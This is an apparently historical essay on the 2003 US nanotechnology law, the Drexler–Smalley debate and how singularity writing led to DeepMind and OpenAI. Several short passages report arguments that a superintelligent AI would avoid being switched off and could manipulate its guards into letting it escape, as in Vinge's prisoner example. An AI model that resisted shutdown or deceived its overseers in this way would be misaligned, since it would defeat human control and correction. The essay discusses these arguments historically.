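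The international comparison is Jones's strongest evidence about funding. If other governments paid for similar research without a fight over Drexler, that suggests the research did not depend on him, although officials abroad could also have read his book. Jones says almost nothing about what happened in Washington, so his post does not refute Keiper's claim about Congress.

McCray's account gives better grounds for doubting the hijacking. The people who asked for the money already had laboratories and plans, and Drexler had not applied for funding. Drexler told Toumey that he would never claim to have inspired most of what people now call nanotechnology, which he described as older research in chemistry, materials science and microscopy under a new name. Scientists and officials used an exciting vision to support requests they had their own reasons to make. Any members of Congress who expected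 assemblers got something else, but nobody had taken the money from a programme to build them.

Those other reasons were strong. Japan's trade ministry had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and Roco's allies used the competition much as DARPA had used the Fifth Generation. The end of the Cold War had weakened the military case for basic science, so its supporters needed an economic one. Chip-makers feared they would soon reach the limits of existing methods. Physicists, chemists and engineers wanted to make up for the stagnant budgets of the 1990s. The American Institute of Physics' *President Requests Significant Increase in FY 2001 Research Budget* (2000) reports that Clinton was also asking for $2.8 billion more across all research. The increase for nanotechnology was equivalent to only about a twelfth of that. The physical sciences would probably have received more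 money in 2001 even if Drexler had never written about nanotechnology.

These causes do not explain why so many different fields asked for it under one name. Pictures of atoms from the tunnelling microscope helped, and the government's brochure for the NNI used the IBM logo spelled out in xenon atoms. But the name owed much to Drexler, who made "nanotechnology" famous after a Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, coined it in 1974 for very precise machining. Stan Williams, who ran a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that Drexler had done the field a lot of harm. Williams had called his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word, but the public used it so widely that he and his colleagues eventually had to adopt it.

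## Nanotechnology as a danger: grey goo, the 2003 Act and the exclusion of molecular manufacturing

In 2003, congressional staff cited Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" while the House was writing a law on nanotechnology. The article, published in *Wired* in April 2000, had no visible effect on the nanotechnology budget for 2001. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades, had given him an early copy of Kurzweil's next book.

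Joy compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building an atomic bomb requires rare materials and large facilities, which governments can monitor. Joy thought the new technologies would mostly require knowledge, so a small group could misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He concluded that scientists should give up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment, and that governments would have to verify that they had.

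Joy took his fear of nanotechnology from Drexler, who had warned in *Engines of Creation* of "gray goo", a mass of escaped replicators that consumes living things faster than anyone can stop it. Drexler's colleague Robert Freitas estimated in 2000 how fast this could happen. He assumed that replicators would use about 100 megajoules of energy for each kilogram of living matter they processed, all of which would become heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner, but the estimate does not show whether anyone could stop them.

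John Seely Brown of Xerox and the writer Paul Duguid replied that Joy had projected the technologies forward while assuming that governments, markets and scientists would do nothing. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, reached far more readers than any of these arguments. In the book, a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny flying machines, which reproduce, learn and begin to kill people.

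### The hearing of 9 April 2003

The House Committee on Science was then considering H.R. 766, a bill to give the NNI a permanent basis in law. For a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, the committee's staff wrote a briefing paper, or charter, which is printed in the transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). The staff noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate". They added that *Prey* had brought his concerns to a wider public.

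Two of the four witnesses came from the circles Joy was writing about: Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute and co-author of a book with Drexler. The other two were Vicki Colvin, a Rice University chemist who studied how nanoparticles behave in the body and the environment, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the committee, said he did not share the fear of grey goo but worried that the debate could turn into grey goo.

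Kurzweil argued against relinquishing nanotechnology. Researchers were advancing it on hundreds of fronts, he said, so nobody could give it up without giving up most of technology, and a ban would drive the work underground. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also replicate themselves but which defenders had kept to a nuisance in an unregulated industry. Winner replied that viruses stay inside computers, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the biosphere. He wanted society to prefer technologies whose effects it could reverse. His objection is serious, because the owner of an infected computer can erase it and start again, which nobody can do with a body or the biosphere.

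David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, asked why anyone expected to build a small self-replicating machine when nobody had built a large one. Peterson answered that molecules of a given kind are identical, so a nanoscale engineer would work with perfect parts, which no ordinary factory has. Colvin thought many of the proposed ways of building replicators were untenable. She pointed out that the NNI's official goals did not include replicators, and she wanted the money spent on studying the health effects of particles already used in cosmetics.

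Before Wu spoke, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had raised a subject that was not on the committee's list of questions. Sherman told Kurzweil he believed Kurzweil had written that a non-biological intelligence would surpass people in roughly 30 years. He asked each witness how long any branch of nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human, and advised them to choose a date too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." Peterson was surprised that the question had come up in Congress.

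### From testimony to statute

Congress was already paying attention to the social effects of nanotechnology before the hearing. When Boehlert introduced H.R. 766 on 13 February, the bill included a research programme on societal and ethical concerns, which the National Academy of Sciences and an NSF workshop had both recommended. Members of both parties also repeatedly brought up genetically modified food, which European consumers had rejected after companies and scientists assured them it was safe. They wanted to prevent a similar rejection of nanotechnology.

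The hearing, and the futurist writing behind it, better explains some of the particular things that went into the law.

| Idea | House text, spring 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI (Kurzweil, Sherman) | "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
| Runaway replicators (Drexler, Joy, *Prey*) | Study of safety standards, covering self-replicating machines and their release | Kept, in nearly the same words |
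| Feasibility of molecular manufacturing (Peterson) | Study of whether it is feasible, how soon, and what research it needs | Study of "molecular self-assembly" |
| Citizens' panels (Winner) | Amendment on the House floor, withdrawn for redrafting | "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate" |
| Fixed share of the budget for societal research (Colvin, Kurzweil) | Sherman's 5 per cent rule, which the committee rejected | No fixed share |

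Sherman wrote the AI amendment, which named a distant danger. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that the committee adopted it on 1 May, three weeks after the hearing, but voted down his proposal to reserve 5 per cent of the research budget for societal and ethical questions.

When the House debated the bill on 7 May, Sherman said he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto, where he talked at length with Drexler and met people from the Singularity Institute, a small group concerned with advanced AI (Congressional Record, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003). If he had only just returned, those meetings probably came after his amendment. Kurzweil's writing is the likelier source of the amendment, since Sherman had mentioned it before he proposed anything. In his 7 May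 speech, Sherman also said that following even some of the bill's safety standards would be enough "to put 'Prey' to rest".

At the hearing Winner asked Congress to have small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen like juries, study nanotechnology and advise on policy. On 7 May Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, offered an amendment to create them. She described panels "assembled to examine important societal issues about nanotechnology", a phrase that also appears in Winner's testimony. Boehlert objected that, according to a study of an earlier American panel on telecommunications, not even its organisers thought it had had any effect. Johnson withdrew the amendment so that staff could reword it. Two days later, in a message published in NetFuture (2003), Winner wrote that "much to everybody's surprise" his proposal had got into the bill.

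The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five civilian agencies. Section 2(b)(10) requires the programme to consider societal concerns, including the use of nanotechnology in "enhancing human intelligence" and in developing superhuman AI. Section 5(c) ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for responsible development. The study was to cover "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI.

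This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the influence of *Collier's* or for Drexler's influence on the 2001 budget. Committee staff named the article and the novel, the sponsor of the AI clause cited Kurzweil's writing, and all of this happened within eight months. Without these texts, Congress would probably still have passed the law and ordered research on nanotechnology's social effects, but it is hard to see why a law on research grants would have mentioned superhuman AI.

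The House also discussed toxicity, a danger with better evidence behind it. Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, wanted to amend the bill to mention toxicological studies. Researchers had recently found scar tissue in the lungs of mice and rats exposed to carbon nanotubes, and he said nobody was paying for more such work. Boehlert opposed the amendment because he thought it was too specific. Section 2(b)(10) of the final Act refers to environmental concerns in general and names artificial intelligence, but does not mention toxicology.

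### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

While Congress was writing provisions on dangerous replicators into law, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and the country's best-known nanotechnologist, was arguing that nobody could build them. Smalley, who had once called himself a fan of Drexler, set out his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

Smalley agreed with Drexler that a single assembler would be far too slow, so useful assemblers would have to copy themselves. He offered two reasons why they could not work:

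- **Fat fingers.** In a typical reaction, between five and fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction completely, a machine would have to hold every one of them. Its fingers would themselves consist of atoms, and there would not be room for them all.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms of the fingers would form bonds with the atom they were carrying, so the machine often could not let go of it in the right place.

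Drexler, Freitas, Peterson and five colleagues replied that year that Smalley had refuted a machine nobody had proposed. In Drexler's design, a single tool, rather than a set of fingers around each atom, would carry a reactive group of atoms on its tip and press it against a chosen spot. The surrounding structure would hold the other atoms in place, as it does in any solid. Stickiness would help if the tip held the group less strongly than the workpiece did, because the group would then transfer on contact. They also pointed to the ribosome, which brings the right molecules together without gripping each atom.

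In December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine based on them could not make steel, copper or silicon chips. If Drexler's machine did not use enzymes, he had to explain what chemistry it did use. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactive molecules together in a dry environment, and that his technical book *Nanosystems* had analysed such a system. Smalley was not persuaded, and in his last letter he told Drexler that he and the people around him "have scared our children".

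Some experiments count against Smalley's strongest claim, that the obstacles are fundamental. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee of Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom. In 2003 a group at Osaka University removed single atoms from a silicon surface and put others back, using mechanical force alone. In both cases a single tip was enough to move the particles and release them. But the researchers worked very slowly, at low temperatures and on carefully prepared surfaces, and their results do not show that anyone could make a gear this way, let alone a machine that makes gears. Drexler still had no experiment to show that molecular manufacturing would work, though Smalley had not shown that it was impossible.

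### How molecular manufacturing became self-assembly

At the April hearing Peterson had asked for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would put their case to a group of unbiased physicists. She said a serious programme would need a decision to pursue the goal and then a large amount of money, and that neither was possible while scientists disagreed about whether the goal was feasible. The bill the House took up in May included almost exactly what she wanted. It ordered the National Academy of Sciences to identify the main barriers to molecular manufacturing and seek a consensus on whether it was feasible. If it was, the Academy was to estimate when manufacturers could use it commercially and recommend a research agenda.

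By December Congress had replaced this with a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules move at random and settle into a pattern because that pattern has the lowest energy. Water does this when it freezes, and chemists already relied on the process. Drexler was instead proposing machines that would put molecules where random motion would not take them.

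The Act passed as a Senate bill, so the change probably came in the Senate or in talks between the two chambers. Drexler's supporters blamed lobbying by nanotechnology companies. The companies had a motive, since hopes and fears about the distant technology were, as Peterson herself had testified, "spilling over" onto products close to market. But there is no record in the Act or the House debate of who asked for the change. The final law ordered a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines but did not order one on whether such machines could be built.

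The National Research Council, which conducts studies for the Academy, answered the question about self-assembly in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the whole initiative. The report concluded that self-assembly was feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It also explained that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each joint has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a structure with 1,000 joints comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time (0.999<sup>1000</sup>). With 10,000 joints, only about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds.

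The committee then chose to consider the broader question that Congress had dropped. It found evidence on both sides:

- Researchers in Australia had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, using a microscope tip to remove one hydrogen atom at a time from a protective layer. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to working at this scale.
- If chip-makers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. Eight halvings take 90 nanometres down to about 0.35, roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms.
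- Biologists had modified proteins to work in conditions far outside those of a living cell, which weakens Smalley's argument that enzyme-like machines must stay in water.
- Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but they described tools that nobody could yet make. To calculate that a structure would be stable does not tell an engineer how to build it.

The committee wrote that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian who worked out the theory of space rockets in 1903, decades before anyone could launch one. The comparison was respectful but did not justify starting a programme. The committee advised agencies to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the long-term vision. Peterson had wanted a verdict that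 would release money for a large project. Instead, researchers would have to produce the evidence first, on ordinary grants.

A few projects on molecular manufacturing did get public money. In 2008 Zyvex, a Texas company whose founder had set out to build Drexler's assemblers, won nearly $10 million with its partners from DARPA and the state of Texas. They worked on removing hydrogen atoms from silicon and building up the exposed areas. The same year a British research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a well-known sceptic, about £1.7 million to test a scheme by Freitas and Ralph Merkle for building diamond atom by atom. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force but did not build diamond. These grants were tiny compared with the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was spending well over $1 billion a year.

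### What the societal clause paid for

The Act's concern with ethics led to new institutions. In fiscal 2001 the NSF had invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none, partly because social scientists had to compete with engineers. The Act instead called for a dedicated centre to study these implications. In 2005 the NSF funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, giving about $6 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, over five years. It also made smaller awards to groups at Harvard and the University of South Carolina.

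Arizona State put Winner's idea into practice in March 2008, when its researchers and their partners ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum. About 70 people at six sites across the country read background papers, questioned experts and wrote recommendations on using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, a subject that matches the wording of section 2(b)(10). At Santa Barbara, some of the money supported Patrick McCray's research on the history of nanotechnology. Neither centre made superhuman AI a main subject, so the Act's reference to it had little visible effect on what anyone studied.

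Research on the hazards of nanoparticles received more money. The government reported spending about $38 million on environmental, health and safety research in fiscal 2006, a little under 3 per cent of the initiative's budget. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a group in Washington, went through the list of projects and found that only about $13 million had gone to those mainly concerned with risk.

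The same fears reached the British government by another route. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials. That spring newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the expression. In June ministers asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a report.

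In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and dealt with the subject in an annex. They were much more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. They recommended that regulators treat these as new substances, that industry avoid releasing them into the environment, and that the British government spend £5 million to £6 million a year on a research centre. Ministers accepted much of the analysis but did not fund the centre, and in 2007 their own advisers criticised them for doing too little research.

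Drexler had also backed away from the grey goo scenario by then. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, argued that a desktop factory would not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a practical reason to build them. They considered deliberate misuse, especially for weapons, a greater danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

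The American law mentioned replicators and superhuman AI, and the British report set replicators aside, but both governments ended up with modest research on nanoparticles. Colvin had asked for that at the 2003 hearing. This similarity suggests that the frightening scenarios affected what politicians discussed and wrote more than what scientists did with the money. The scenarios may still have helped Colvin's field indirectly, by giving governments a reason to ask whether nanotechnology was safe.

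### The argument over speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought such scenarios did damage. His 2007 article "If and Then", in the journal *NanoEthics*, examined how ethicists wrote about technologies that did not exist. A typical argument says that *if* engineers could connect brains directly to computers, some people would gain an unfair advantage, and *then* concludes that society must decide now how to respond. Readers who would have doubted the first half end up debating the second, and the improbable technology seems to be on its way. Nordmann believed that ethical concern was scarce, and that ethicists who devoted it to imaginary problems had less left for real ones and lent credibility to the technology's promoters.

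Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that ethicists should not choose their subjects by probability alone, because an unlikely outcome may matter a great deal. She also argued that people need to think about distant possibilities to decide which to pursue, and that waiting until a technology is close would leave research without guidance. Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, took a middle position in 2010. He thought speculation about remote technologies could help people explore what they value, but should not be treated as advice on decisions governments must make now.

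The American record supports part of Nordmann's case. In 2003 Congress explicitly included superhuman AI in the law but not toxicology, even though concerns about toxicology had laboratory evidence to support them. His claim about scarce attention is harder to confirm. At the hearing Peterson supported more money for Colvin's research, and Sherman, the member most worried about AI, spoke for Bell's toxicology amendment on the House floor. The NSF's social scientists mostly worked on public opinion, regulation, history and enhancement, so speculation had not taken over their field. Roache's argument applies better to AI than to grey goo. In 2003 superhuman AI was as speculative as a replicator, but by 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build it.

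### Sherman after 2003

Sherman kept warning about AI after most of his colleagues had forgotten the clause. He gave a speech in December 2007 and updated it in 2013. In *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) cited the hearing and said the experts had agreed that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. The transcript does not support this. Only Kurzweil and Peterson had given figures close to 25, and both advocated the technologies they were forecasting. Colvin, the only laboratory scientist on the panel, had said 45.

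He also distinguished intelligence from ambition, by which he meant an instinct to survive and a desire to change the environment in order to do so. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. A very intelligent computer might be more like the washing machine. He had therefore urged DARPA to design computers that were as useful as possible without being self-aware, or at least without being ambitious.

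Sherman used the words "self-awareness" and "ambition" again in June 2026, in two amendments he submitted to a House bill. In one *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), he proposed widening a definition to cover AI that might threaten human control of critical infrastructure or government functions, as well as systems with signs of self-awareness, "ambition" or "shutdown avoidance". His examples of ambition now included misalignment, recursive self-improvement and verifiable deception, all terms that AI safety researchers use. In the other *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), he asked Congress to declare that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control whether their systems could develop self-awareness, ambition or the ability to copy themselves.

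Sherman submitted both amendments to the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may debate. A submission commits only its sponsor, so these show his persistence but not support in Congress. In 2003, by contrast, he was a member of the committee that wrote the bill, and his colleagues accepted his wording before the bill reached the floor.

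## The singularity and the founding of AI laboratories, 1965–2018

In 2003, Ray Kurzweil told Congress that machines would outthink people within 26 years, drawing on an argument from the 1960s. It holds that if people build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine can build a better one still, and machines will quickly far surpass people. For decades the argument had almost no effect on funding. Between 2010 and 2015, a few people who took it seriously founded DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the most important AI laboratories, largely with money from others who had read the same books and blogs.

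### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, worked out how this might happen. Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the infant Newton's would cost only slightly more than the baby's. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

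In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

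People who quote this passage often leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good wrote it during the Cold War. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which the writer James Barrat later published, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

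Good's paper, like Feynman's talk on nanotechnology, became famous long after he wrote it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, did much to revive the idea. He first used the word "singularity" in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The word came from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose use of it Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design. But Ulam's sentence refers only to accelerating technology, and Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

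Vinge (1993) developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor that March. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

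Vinge also doubted that people could contain such a machine. If a prisoner thought a million times faster than the guards, one hour for the guards would be about 114 years for the prisoner, long enough to devise "helpful advice" for the guards that would lead to the prisoner's escape. Drexler had proposed building strict rules into the machine instead. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. NASA printed the paper in its proceedings, but there is no sign that it changed what the agency did.

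Kurzweil (2001) put numbers to the idea of a singularity in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. That speed had doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 was doubling every year. He argued that the pace of technical progress as a whole was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

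That figure comes from counting each decade at the speed reached by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the next 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. With smooth growth the total is about 14,800, but this difference matters much less than the assumption that the doubling will continue for a century. Kurzweil was also more optimistic than Vinge. He expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence would still belong to human civilisation.

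### The premises and the main objection

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument formally after an invitation to speak at a conference about the singularity in 2009. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it three premises, each of which assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
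2. Within decades after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within decades after that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers mainly supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it. Good's reasoning supports the third premise, and it assumes that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately larger improvement in the next design. Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist the argument was to deny this assumption, but critics have often attacked other points, such as whether general intelligence is a coherent idea or whether human-level AI will come soon.

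Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. What happens next depends on how much harder each further doubling is:

| Work needed for each new doubling | Time that successive doublings take |
|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, all within 4 years |
| Twice as much | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years |
| Three times as much | 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years |

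Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager writing online, described an intelligence explosion in 1996 and predicted a singularity by 2021. He later restated the problem, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as one about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that returns on research usually fall because researchers find the easy ideas first. Between 1971 and 2014 chip-makers kept doubling hardware capacity, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so they needed far more money and people. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also points out that fast growth often stops. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026, when the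 actual population was a little over eight billion.

Thorstad is right that the most dramatic versions of the argument need much better evidence than past trends. In one model by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

His evidence is weaker against a milder version. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, and human researchers are slow and expensive to train. A company with an AI that could do research could run as many copies as its computers allowed. If the supply of AI researchers grew faster than the problems got harder, progress would speed up, at least until chip shortages or slow experiments limited it. In 1993 Vinge had described the opposite outcome, in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware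 and its performance levels off. When Chalmers was writing, nobody could measure which case applied, because no machine did AI research.

### Yudkowsky's institute

The argument circulated outside universities for most of the 1990s, including on the mailing list of the Extropians, technological optimists with strong libertarian leanings. Members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and uploading minds into computers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote there, and an archived message, *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, shows that subscribers were sharing Kurzweil's essay in early 2001.

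The Extropians overlapped with Drexler's supporters. In May 2000, the Foresight Institute reported in the first post on its new blog that Yudkowsky had published "Coding a Transhuman AI", a plan for a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple he knew through these circles. Yudkowsky was twenty and wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it.

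Yudkowsky gave up that assumption over the next few years. He came to think that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so its makers would have to give it good goals before it became powerful. By about 2002 he had concluded that his own project could have killed everyone. He described this change in a series of blog posts, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), where he wrote that he had finally understood that "Nature was still allowed to kill you" however well you had followed the rules. The institute turned from building AI to studying how to make it safe, which he called the problem of Friendly AI.

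Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that making a powerful AI safe would take longer than building one, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that people who wanted to build AI kept telling him someone else would build it first if he delayed, and that nobody could see what the problem required while watching their rivals. Legg replied that Yudkowsky's group was one of many and had chosen a harder version of the problem, so another group would probably finish first, and Yudkowsky's work would then make little difference to humanity's future.

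The Singularity Institute achieved little technically, and even sympathetic outsiders doubted its competence. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed with many of Karnofsky's complaints, especially those about its past organisation. The institute's influence came mainly from the people it introduced to each other.

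### Peter Thiel and DeepMind

One of those people was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, he met Yudkowsky in 2005 through the Foresight Institute. Thiel became the Singularity Institute's most important donor and backed its Singularity Summits, annual conferences that began at Stanford in 2006. Speakers at the first included Kurzweil, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The summits helped bring the subject into universities, since Chalmers wrote his paper after speaking at one.

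Legg came to the subject through Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He has said that he read it around the turn of the century, accepted its forecast that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. In a written interview in 2011, he gave the same date and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". At University College London he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who was studying neuroscience to learn how to build AI.

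In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis later said that they went because Thiel was sponsoring it, and that they had spent a year planning how to reach him. Yudkowsky introduced them at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel had played competitive chess as a boy, so he talked about why the bishop and the knight balance each other so well instead of pitching his company. Thiel invited them back the next day, and his fund became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's posts, also invested and joined the board.

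The timing and the testimony suggest that futurist writing mattered to DeepMind's founding. Its founders set out to build general AI when few academics would use the phrase, two years before the results that drew investors to AI companies. Hassabis would have tried to build it without Vinge's or Yudkowsky's writing, because he had wanted to since his teens. But he needed an investor who already found the goal plausible, and he went looking for one at a conference about the singularity.

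Technical results played a larger part in the next stage. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. It got about 15 per cent of the images wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Google bought their small company in 2013. That December DeepMind published a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to set up a laboratory. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to newspaper reports.

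Facebook built a large research group under LeCun, who has always dismissed fears of an intelligence explosion. Technology companies would therefore have spent heavily on AI after 2012 even if no one had written about superintelligence. The writing had more effect on the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. DeepMind's founders made Google agree not to use their work for weapons and to set up an ethics board, which reportedly met only once. Other sellers of AI companies did not demand these conditions.

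### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Bostrom organised ideas that he, Yudkowsky and others had developed over fifteen years into a continuous argument. He reasoned that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If one project got far enough ahead, it could gain an advantage that no rival could overcome, so a mistake in its machine's goals could be permanent. Bostrom also warned that competing developers would cut back on safety to stay ahead, and proposed that people develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity".

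O'Sullivan complains that Bostrom did no technical AI research and made wild speculation look scientific by classifying it. He accepts, though, that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* moved the subject from obscure blogs into boardrooms. In August 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk had already invested in DeepMind, he said, to keep an eye on AI developments rather than to make money.

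In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. Hassabis, Bostrom and Musk attended. The participants drew up an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. Less than two weeks after the meeting, Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and that summer it chose 37 projects to fund.

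Musk's own statements link the book directly to the grant. Laboratories spent the money on what the writers had asked for, which is unusual in this history. But the grant was small, since Google had paid at least forty times as much for one company of about 75 people.

### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two essays on machine intelligence in February and March 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wanted governments to regulate its development. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic.

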